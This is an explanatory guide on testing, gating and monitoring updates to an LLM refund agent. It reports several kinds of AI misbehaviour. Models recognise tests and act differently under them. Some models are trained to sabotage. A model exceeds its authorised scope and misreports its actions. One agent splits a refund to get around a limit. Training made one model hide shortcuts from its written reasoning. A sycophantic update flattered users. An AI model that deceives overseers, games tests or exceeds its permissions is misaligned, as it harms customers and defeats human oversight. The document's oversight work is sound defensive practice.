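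Petri's scores have the same limits as attack success rates. Anthropic says the absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic warns that different rates across models may partly reflect a failure to find the setup that would make each one misbehave. The airline should use the same seeds, auditor and judge for both versions, and then let the auditor develop new scenarios for each.

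The auditing method itself needs to be tested on models with known faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

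### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognizing a test, mentioning it in written reasoning and acting on it are different. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers' reports usually count only mentions, so they can miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

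*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by showing them 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asking which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. The Anthropic comparison runs from the small Haiku to the large Opus, so size may explain part of that family's increase.

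The measurement has its own biases. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and the choice of questions changed the scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They therefore treat their result as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

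An update can look safer than it is if the new version recognizes more tests as tests. Suppose both versions of the refund agent exceed their permissions in 10% of situations they take to be real and 1% of those they take to be tests (invented figures). The old version recognizes 30% of the airline's tests, so its measured rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%, or 7.3%. The new version recognizes 80%, so its measured rate is 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, although the new version behaves no better with customers. Recognizing tests can also make an update look less safe than it is, because a model may act recklessly if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

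*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results on how much models act on this awareness. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little effect on the answers. In others, such thoughts made a model refuse more often or take fewer covert actions. Another study found that models trained on documents about how evaluations work then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. An update whose training data includes more writing about AI evaluations might raise scores in the same way.

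### Making tests harder to recognize

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic also revised the seeds. These changes reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, but Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much they reduced unspoken awareness. The changes also led some models to take less drastic action on their own initiative, probably because opportunities for misconduct were harder to notice. A lower score on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the agent missed the opportunity.

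Evaluators can also use more of the real system. Anthropic describes a Petri add-on called Dish that runs tests with the instructions and scaffold a model has in actual use. In related research published by Anthropic, giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised its win rate in comparisons of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%, though it still lost most of them. The added realism didn't significantly change the measured rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

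The airline has the agent's real instructions and scaffold, and it can make a test more natural by starting from real requests instead of an invented customer. Some scenarios will still look suspicious to the agent whatever the details, because a test of misconduct has to offer an opportunity for it. Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes, but the airline can't do this with a rented model.

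Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable each test is alongside its score. The airline can also check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test by giving each version the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If the new version exceeds its permissions in 1% of the tasks with these signs and 6% of the tasks without them, the 1% figure is a poor guide to real use. If both rates are 1%, the agent may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognized both sets of tasks as tests.

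## Deciding whether to release, restrict or roll back an update

A new version of the airline's refund agent may handle ordinary requests better overall but fail on some that the old version handled and be vulnerable to more attacks. If the airline decides how to weigh these results only after seeing them, people who want the update can treat the good ones as decisive. The airline can make this harder with a release gate, a set of conditions written in advance that a new version must meet before customers use it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, argues that companies need rules connecting test results to actions, such as blocking a release, because otherwise even well-designed tests may not affect what companies do.

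### How much to retest

Running every test after every update would be slow, so the airline must first decide how much to retest. Zhou's framework reruns a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts, the method of finding documents or a large part of the documents changes. An agent needs a longer list of triggers because its tools, memory and permissions can also change. The airline could sort updates by what they could affect.

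| Update to the refund agent | What it could affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or reasoning effort | Every decision | Everything, including a fresh search for attacks |
| Reworded instructions | Every decision, since the model reads all the instructions each time | Everything |
| Refund limit raised from €400 to €800 | The cost of each error and what a fraudster can gain | Everything, with new tasks between €400 and €800 |
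| One fare corrected in the lookup tool | Requests that involve this fare | Those requests and a random sample of others |
| Alarm from the rented model, cause unknown | Unknown | The ordinary refund tests, then everything if they show a change |
| New colours in the chat window | Nothing that the model reads | A spot check of 20 requests |

The table leaves out the size of an update because size is a poor guide to effect. A single instruction from Anthropic limited text between tool calls to 25 words, yet one evaluation of Claude Code showed a 3% drop. An airline, by contrast, could spend months moving its booking database to new servers without changing any refund decisions.

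Passing a 20-request spot check is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that fails 14% of the time would still pass about one time in twenty. A spot check is enough only if the change can't affect what the model receives. The airline can check this directly by sending the same request through both versions and comparing checksums of everything the scaffold passes to the model. If the checksums differ, the update needs more than a spot check.

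The effects of small updates also accumulate, so the airline should run all its tests after, say, ten partial assessments in a row. It should always test the complete configuration it plans to release.

### Contracts, risk groups and gates

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a process for companies that rent a model and can't control its updates. The company first writes a production contract, which lists rules for the model's behavior and sets measurable thresholds. It then groups its tests by risk, so that a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update pending review if any group falls short. The company can then adapt its prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

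One example is an assistant that writes database code. To pass, it must succeed on more than 95% of the tests of complex database code, including some mandatory ones. It must also format its data correctly every time and commit no security violations.

The approach was tested on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts about login code, data validation and structured output. Each prompt was run by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, while structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. Either change could break a program that expects the old format.

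Whether a change counts as a fault can depend on the contract. When a prompt lacked some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. A company might want either behaviour, so there is good reason to write the rule before testing.

Chishti and colleagues call this an exploratory validation, and it is weak evidence about how well such gates work. The paper gives no pass rates, so readers can't check whether an overall score would have hidden the failures. A prompt that passes all five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one test the next day. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could also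 explain it.

They chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them properly. A 100% threshold can reject a reliable agent, because one that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. Such a threshold makes sense for a data format, which ordinary code can enforce, but less sense for judgements about refunds.

### A gate for the refund agent

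Suppose the airline writes down the first two columns of this table, then runs the tests and fills in the rest.

| Test | Condition written in advance | Result (invented figures) | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the test | Both configurations recorded; crashes and timeouts in under 1% of runs | 0.4% | Yes |
| 1,300 ordinary requests, in the same proportions as real ones | 95% interval for the change in success rate lies above −2 points | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) | Yes |
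| The 1,053 cancelled flights among them | The same margin | −0.3 (−1.6 to +1.0) | Yes |
| 150 critical tasks, five runs per version | At most one confirmed negative flip | 1 | Yes |
| Fresh search for attacks, with 40 forbidden payments as goals | At most 3 more payments obtained than from the old version | 6 from the old, 8 from the new | Yes |
| All runs except attacks | No severe violations | 1 | No |

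The airline set the non-inferiority margin at 2 percentage points because, at 100 requests a day, a decline of that size means two more wrong decisions a day, the most it judged it could correct. With 1,300 requests, an update that is as good as the current version has about an 80% chance of passing if 6.5% of decisions flip between right and wrong. Decisions about cancelled flights have to meet the margin separately because nobody checks them.

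Critical tasks are ones where an error would be costly or hard to notice, such as a request that requires an identity check. A confirmed negative flip is a task that the old version got right in all five runs and the new version got right in at most two. This definition excludes most flips due to chance. An unchanged agent that succeeds on each task 95% of the time would exceed the limit of one confirmed negative flip less than 1% of the time. The definition catches tasks that the update has broken, but it would usually miss a task whose success rate fell from 95% to 70%.

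The airline's list of severe violations includes paying the wrong person, revealing another passenger's data, getting around the refund limit and announcing a payment that the refund tool never made. A single violation blocks the release however good the averages are, even if the software stopped the attempt. Here, the new version split a €600 refund into two payments of €300. The rule excludes violations provoked by red-team attacks, because a red team with enough attempts will nearly always provoke one.

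Blocking the update leaves the old version in service, and the old version may have the same fault. The airline should repeat the failed task many times with both versions. If the old version also splits payments, the airline can change the refund tool so that the €400 limit applies to the total paid out on each booking. This change is also an update, so it needs its own tests.

Some results justify a restricted release. If a version fails only on partly used tickets, the airline can use it for cancelled flights and send the other requests to a person. The software that sorts the requests then has to be reliable, because a misfiled request about a partly used ticket would go to the version that failed on those tickets.

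The airline also needs a rule for repeated attempts. A version that is exactly 2 points worse has a 2.5% chance of meeting the margin by luck. If engineers submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 22%, so the airline should use a stricter threshold, as well as new tasks, for each resubmission.

Comparing each version only with the last one also permits a slow decline. An update that lowers the score by half a point is more likely than not to pass this gate, and five such updates would together exceed the 2-point margin. A fixed minimum, such as 94% of ordinary requests correct, prevents this.

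### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A release gate can only block faults that its conditions cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

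OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including one to the model's use of memory and one that trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

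Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress.

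The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but it had no release test for it and hadn't told the testers to look for it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

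The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A refund agent trained on customer satisfaction might likewise raise its ratings by paying claims that the fare rules forbid.

### Recording informal judgement

OpenAI concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

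This is a single case, however, and OpenAI described it after learning the outcome. OpenAI gave no figures for how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers object to most changes, acting on every objection would stop most releases. The testers also did not identify the fault, since some were more concerned about tone and style.

Such impressions are more useful if the airline records them before it decides. A tester who objects should note the configuration, the conversation that seemed wrong, the harm that might follow and a test that could settle the matter. Someone then has to run that test before the release. If the tester can't say what is wrong, they can read 20 pairs of replies from the two versions, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the worse reply in each pair. If they pick the new version's reply in 16 of the 20 pairs, which would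 be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.01), the airline has a good reason to delay the release and look for the cause.

The airline can also use these records to judge how much weight to give the testers' unease. In an invented example, the testers objected to 6 of 20 updates, and 3 of those 6 later caused trouble, compared with 1 of the other 14. The airline would then have some reason to delay an update whenever the testers object, although 20 updates give only a rough estimate.

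### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

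*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a new OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The evaluations covered whether the model stayed within its authorized scope and how it reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when this could be unsafe. A refund agent with these faults might exceed its limit and then misreport what it had paid.

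The decision to stop the release is consistent with OpenAI's promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Outsiders would need the scores and thresholds to tell whether OpenAI applied a rule written in advance or its managers made a judgement after seeing the results.

A comparison with the previous version also depends on how good that version was and who tested it, so the same update could pass one evaluator's test and fail another's. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

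Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models. He wants governments to assess models before release. OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed will remain important for its successors.

A release gate also comes too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

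### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators also have to decide when an updated system needs a new assessment. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count.

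The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Companies therefore need to check which date now applies to them. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing but not customer refunds. The airline can still use the definition in its own rules.

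Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold determines who has legal duties. It would be a poor guide to when to retest an agent, because rewording the agent's instructions takes no training.

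In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without another submission. For example, a company might retrain its software on images from new scanners, as long as the software's accuracy stays above a stated level.

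### Approving a version or a procedure

If the airline approves each version separately, it can base each decision on evidence about that particular configuration, but the vendor may retire a model before the airline has finished assessing it. Approving a procedure for changes is faster, but relies on the procedure to catch harmful updates. If 2 of the airline's 20 updates a year are harmful and the procedure stops 80% of those, one will get through about every two and a half years.

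The airline can test the gate by preparing ten deliberately damaged versions of the agent, for instance by deleting a fare rule from the instructions, and counting how many the gate stops. If it stops all ten, the airline can be 95% confident that it would stop at least 74% of similar faults. This doesn't cover faults that nobody thought of. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-4o, for example, contained no test for sycophancy.

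A plan also has to describe its changes in advance. The airline can do this for new fares and small edits to its instructions, but not for a new model from its vendor. It could approve a procedure for the changes it controls and require a separate decision for each new model or wider permission. Zhou also recommends dividing responsibility among developers, independent validators and domain experts. The engineers who built an update should not be able to waive a condition it failed.

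### Rolling back and its limits

OpenAI was able to roll back the GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. But if an airline rents a model, the vendor may have retired the old version. Before each release, the airline should check how long the old version will remain available, and require stronger evidence for an update that it can't reverse.

Restoring the old model and scaffold may not restore the agent's old behavior. Suppose the booking system began using a new date format a week after the update. The old version has never handled that format, and its memory may now contain notes written by the new version. Rolling back would then create a configuration that nobody has tested. The airline can prepare by saving the agent's memory before the update and regularly running the old version on a few dozen requests with current data and tools. It should also check whether a rollback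 would bring back a security weakness that the update fixed.

Emergency fixes also need tests because they create new configurations, as OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night did. For a fix like this, the airline could first run only the critical tasks and the checks for severe violations, which take less time than the full gate, and complete the rest afterwards.

A rollback also does not reverse payments already made. After four days at 100 requests a day, employees would have 400 decisions to review, including refusals that customers may not have challenged. They can find these decisions only if the airline recorded which version made each one.

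If no version is safe to use, the airline can set the agent's refund limit to zero, so that it only drafts decisions for employees to approve. Reviewing 100 requests a day at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, or two to three employees. An airline that no longer has those employees may have to choose between keeping an agent it knows is faulty and leaving customers without refunds.

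## Monitoring the agent after release

A fault that affects one refund request in 10,000 has only a 12% chance of appearing in the 1,300 ordinary requests of the airline's release gate. Suppose the new version passes and handles 1,000 requests a day, ten times as many as before. The fault will then occur about once every ten days, and the airline can find it if someone is checking what the agent does.

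Real use also changes in ways that no test covered. Customers may start sending claims written by their own AI assistants, or learn from each other which phrases get a refund. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real interactions.

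The agent can also start to fail without any change to its configuration. For example, the airport's data service might start to label long delays as cancellations. The agent would then pay full refunds for flights that left six hours late, even though it applied the fare rules correctly. A test with saved bookings would not detect this because those bookings would still have the old labels.

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies. It warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

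### What to log

The airline can investigate a decision only if it recorded what the agent saw and did.

| What to log | Example (invented) | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Scaffold 5.2.0, instructions version 31, with checksums | Finding every decision that a faulty version made |
| Everything the agent received | The customer's message, the booking and the fare rules, as they were at the time | Working out the correct answer later |
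| Each tool call and response | Refund of €140 requested and accepted at 14:02 | Comparing what the agent did with what it told the customer |
| Attempts that the software blocked | Refund of €600 rejected | Finding faults that have not yet done harm |
| Written reasoning, if the provider returns it | Full text or a summary, marked as such | Looking for signs of intent |
| Later events | A complaint or a reversed payment | Finding errors that nobody noticed at the time |
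| Checks | The monitor's version and verdict; who reviewed the case and why | Estimating how many errors the checks miss |

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logs are hard to combine when a system's parts run in different places. The model's provider, the scaffold, the booking system and the bank may each log part of a single refund, so all their entries for it need the same case number. If their clocks differ by a minute, the combined log may seem to show the agent announcing a payment before making it.

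### Checking every action, a sample or flagged cases

Ordinary code can check every payment before it goes through, for example by rejecting any refund larger than the fare. Such checks take little compute and can prevent harm, but they can't judge whether a doctor's letter justifies an exception. An AI monitor is a second model that reads each run and flags possible violations. It can cover more of the rules, but it makes mistakes.

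Suppose the monitor flags 22 of the 1,000 requests each day, and employees who read them find that 2 are real violations (invented figures). The other 20 are false alarms, so the airline should count only the confirmed cases. Reading flagged requests is efficient because it lets employees find 2 violations by reading only 22 requests. However, they learn nothing about violations among the 978 requests that the monitor passed.

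Complaints have a similar weakness, because a customer who receives too much money has no reason to complain. One participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The airline therefore also needs people to check a random sample of requests, including those nobody has flagged.

### An alarm rule for the refund agent

The two confirmed violations a day are an average, and the count varies by chance. The airline needs a rule for deciding when a high count is worth investigating. If violations occur independently at the usual rate of 0.2%, the probability of exactly *k* in a day is approximately

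P(*k*) = 2ᵏ*e*⁻²/*k*!

Adding the probabilities for eight or more gives 0.0011, or about 1 day in 900. The airline could sound an alarm whenever a day's count reaches eight, and expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

But this rule is slow to detect a moderate change. If the violation rate doubles to 0.4%, the chance of eight or more violations in a day is still only 5.1%. The alarm would take about 20 days on average to sound, and in that time the agent would commit about 40 more violations than usual. There is a 21% chance that the alarm would not sound within 30 days.

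The rule is slow because it considers each day separately, so a week with five violations every day never triggers it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

new total = max(0, old total + today's violations − 3)

The airline subtracts 3 because 3 is midway between the usual two violations a day and the four it wants to detect. The total keeps falling back to zero at the usual rate but rises by about one a day at the doubled rate. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 7, as it does in this invented week.

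| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

No day came close to eight violations, but the chart signals an alarm on day 7. It gives a false alarm about once every 890 days, about as often as the daily rule, but detects a doubled violation rate in about 7 days on average, compared with 20 for the daily rule.

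The daily rule is still better at catching a sudden jump. Eight violations in one day trigger it immediately, but they raise the running total from zero to only 5. The airline could use both rules and accept false alarms no more often than about once every 450 days.

Both rules need adjusting when traffic changes. On a day with 2,000 requests, four violations would be normal, so the airline should subtract 0.3% of the day's requests instead of always subtracting 3. A cluster of similar claims, such as those after a snowstorm, can also set off an alarm even if the agent handles other requests as well as before. A single severe violation, such as paying the wrong person, should trigger an investigation.

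### Estimating what the monitor misses

Suppose employees also read 50 randomly chosen requests a day from those the monitor passed. After 30 days they have read 1,500 of about 29,340 and found 3 violations (invented figures). The estimated number of missed violations is

3/1,500 × 29,340 ≈ 59

Over the same month, employees confirmed 60 violations among the flagged cases. The monitor therefore seems to catch about half of all violations, and the agent's true violation rate is closer to 0.4% than 0.2%.

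The estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases. The 95% interval for the number of missed violations is about 12 to 172, so the monitor may catch anywhere from 26% to 83% of violations. If employees had found no missed violations in the sample, the total number missed could still be as high as about 59.

The airline can estimate missed violations more precisely, without reading more requests, by sampling risky requests more heavily. Suppose 200 of the requests passed each day involve partly used tickets or exceptions to the rules. Employees could read 40 of these and 10 of the other 778. Each violation they find in the first group represents 5 violations, and each one in the second group represents about 78. This works well if nearly all the missed violations are in the risky group. If they are not, finding a single violation in the second group can change the estimate substantially.

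The reviewers need checking too, because someone who reads 50 mostly correct decisions a day may stop paying attention. The airline can mix in a few old cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

### When an update changes the warning signs

The alarm rules can work even if the monitor misses half of all violations, as long as that share stays the same. An update can change it. Suppose the old version usually wrote "I'll make an exception" in its reasoning before it paid a forbidden claim, and the monitor relies heavily on that phrase. If the new version pays the same claims without writing the phrase, the number of confirmed violations falls, and the airline may think the agent has improved.

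An accident at Google shows that training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

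Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the same run, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Someone who monitored only the wording would therefore have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

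This small run did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show how often released updates have this problem. But an airline that rents a model usually can't find out whether something similar happened in training. The problem may also be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier AI systems monitorable are weakening.

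The airline therefore has to revalidate its monitor for each new version, just as it retests the agent. It could collect 50 runs with known violations from each version and give them to the monitor without labels. Suppose the monitor catches 45 of the old version's violations and 31 of the new one's (invented figures). The new version could then commit 45% more violations (0.90/0.62 = 1.45) while the monitor catches the same number. The airline should also include a few hundred correct runs, because the new version might write longer replies that the monitor wrongly flags.

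Known violations by a new version are hard to obtain because no customer has used it yet. Some will come from the release tests and red-teaming. The airline can also instruct a copy of the agent to break a particular rule, but these violations may look different from those the agent commits unprompted. Employees should therefore read a larger random sample in the first weeks after a release, perhaps 100 requests a day instead of 50. The airline should also restart the CUSUM at zero and set a new usual rate, since the old rate reflects the old agent's behavior and how accurately the monitor judged it.

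Checks on an agent's actions are more likely to stay valid after an update than checks on its wording. A refund above the fare is a violation regardless of the agent's version or stated reasoning. But an update can change what other actions indicate. For example, if the old version looked up a booking twice only when it was confused, repeated lookups were a useful warning, but they would be useless for a new version that always looks up the booking twice.

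If the airline replaces the monitor's own model, it should compare the old and new monitors on saved runs, as it does with graders.

### Gaps in current practice

For AI 800-4, NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the findings into six kinds of monitoring, covering functions, infrastructure, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects. They also listed gaps and barriers, several of which affect the refund agent.

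| Gap or barrier in AI 800-4 | What it means for the airline |
|---|---|
| No trusted standards for methods and tools | It has to justify its own sampling rates and alarm limits |
| No established baselines or thresholds | It can't tell whether 0.2% is a normal rate for agents of this kind |
| Correct answers that are missing, late or costly | Employees have to work out each refund from the fare rules |
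| Difficulty detecting drift | A slow change in the requests may look like a change in the agent |
| Little visibility into models and their use | The airline can't see inside the model, and the model's maker can't see the payments |
| Little sharing of incidents | Another airline may already have found the same fault |
| Deceptive behaviour | An agent that recognizes the monitor may act differently |

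The list records what practitioners and researchers said, not how common or serious each problem is. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it misses more recent work on agents. The list is still useful as a checklist, particularly where it shows that organizations collect data without deciding how to use it. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The airline can avoid this by deciding in advance who receives an alarm, how soon they must look at it and who may set the agent's refund limit to zero.

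### Turning incidents into tests

Each confirmed failure can become a test for later versions. Suppose a customer has two bookings under one email address and asks for a refund on the cancelled one, but the agent refunds the other. The airline prepares this case the same way as its other test tasks.

Engineers then test whether the current version fails again. If it makes this mistake in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, while 30 runs have a 4% chance. Engineers also need enough runs after a repair. Thirty runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%.

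A test that repeats the original message exactly may lead to a repair that works only for that message. The airline should write variants with different wording, different amounts and three bookings instead of two, and hide some of them from the engineers who fix the fault. It should also write a version in which the customer really does want a refund for the other booking, because otherwise an agent that always chose the cancelled flight would pass.

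The airline should treat attempts that the software blocked the same way, because they reveal faults before any money is lost. But it should keep tests based on incidents separate from its random sample of requests. It chose those tests because the agent had failed, so including them in the sample would make the agent's estimated success rate too low.

### Reassessment without an update

Rao and colleagues list as unsettled when to re-evaluate a deployed system, including whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events. The airline can re-evaluate its agent on a schedule and also when events call for it.

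| Event | Why old results may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed violations set off an alarm | The agent may fail more often than it did in testing | Retest the types of request involved, then everything if the cause is unknown |
| A severe violation | The gate missed a serious fault | Require approval for every payment, then retest critical tasks |
| A different mix of requests | The weights in the old score are out of date | Recalculate the score and add tasks of the growing type |
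| A change in an outside data source | The tests contain the old kind of data | Retest requests that use the source |
| A new attack or test method | Earlier evaluators couldn't look for the weakness | Try it on the current version |
| Six months without any of these | Small changes may have gone unnoticed | Run the full set of tests |

A change in the mix of requests can lower the agent's overall performance even if it handles each type as well as before. In the airline's 200-task test, the weighted score was 95.7%, based on real requests in which partly used tickets made up 9% and cancelled flights 81%. If those shares change to 20% and 70%, the same test results give a weighted score of 94.9%.

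New test methods can reveal new facts about a model that has been in use for months. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not exist yet. An airline whose monitor relied on that model's reasoning would have had good reason to retest the monitor, even though the agent had not changed.

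An incident can also show that the testing procedure itself needs reassessment. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of its evaluations.

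### Privacy and cost

Complete logs of refund requests contain names, travel plans and sometimes medical letters. Even with names removed, a flight number and the time of a message may identify a passenger. Summaries of thousands of conversations reveal less about each customer, but an employee can't use them to decide whether a particular refund was correct. Rao and colleagues cite research on this trade-off between privacy and detail.

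The airline can store customers' identities separately from the conversations, give reviewers only the cases they must check, and record who opens each one. It can also delete full conversations after a fixed period. Before deleting them, it should turn incidents and part of the random sample into test cases with invented personal details, or it will have nothing to replay when the next version arrives. Privacy promises may prevent it from sending a log to the model's maker, even when the fault is probably in the model.

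Reviewers' time is likely to be the main expense. At ten minutes per request, reading all 1,000 would take 167 hours a day. Reading the 22 flagged cases and a random sample of 50 would take 12 hours. To halve the width of the interval for missed violations, the airline would need a sample about four times as large, which would add 25 hours a day.

Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organizations avoid monitoring because of its cost. Rao and colleagues also quote a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a slightly weaker model or more expensive computation, so that people can still monitor their agents. For the airline, this could mean choosing a model whose provider returns the full reasoning over a slightly more accurate one that returns only a summary. Although the random sample finds only about three violations a month, cutting it to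 save money would leave the airline unable to tell whether violations had fallen or the monitor had begun to miss more of them.

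## Audits and the evidence another evaluator needs

The airline that wants to deploy an update also writes the tests, grades the results and decides what counts as a violation. An independent auditor has less reason to want the update to pass, and may question assumptions that everyone at the airline shares.

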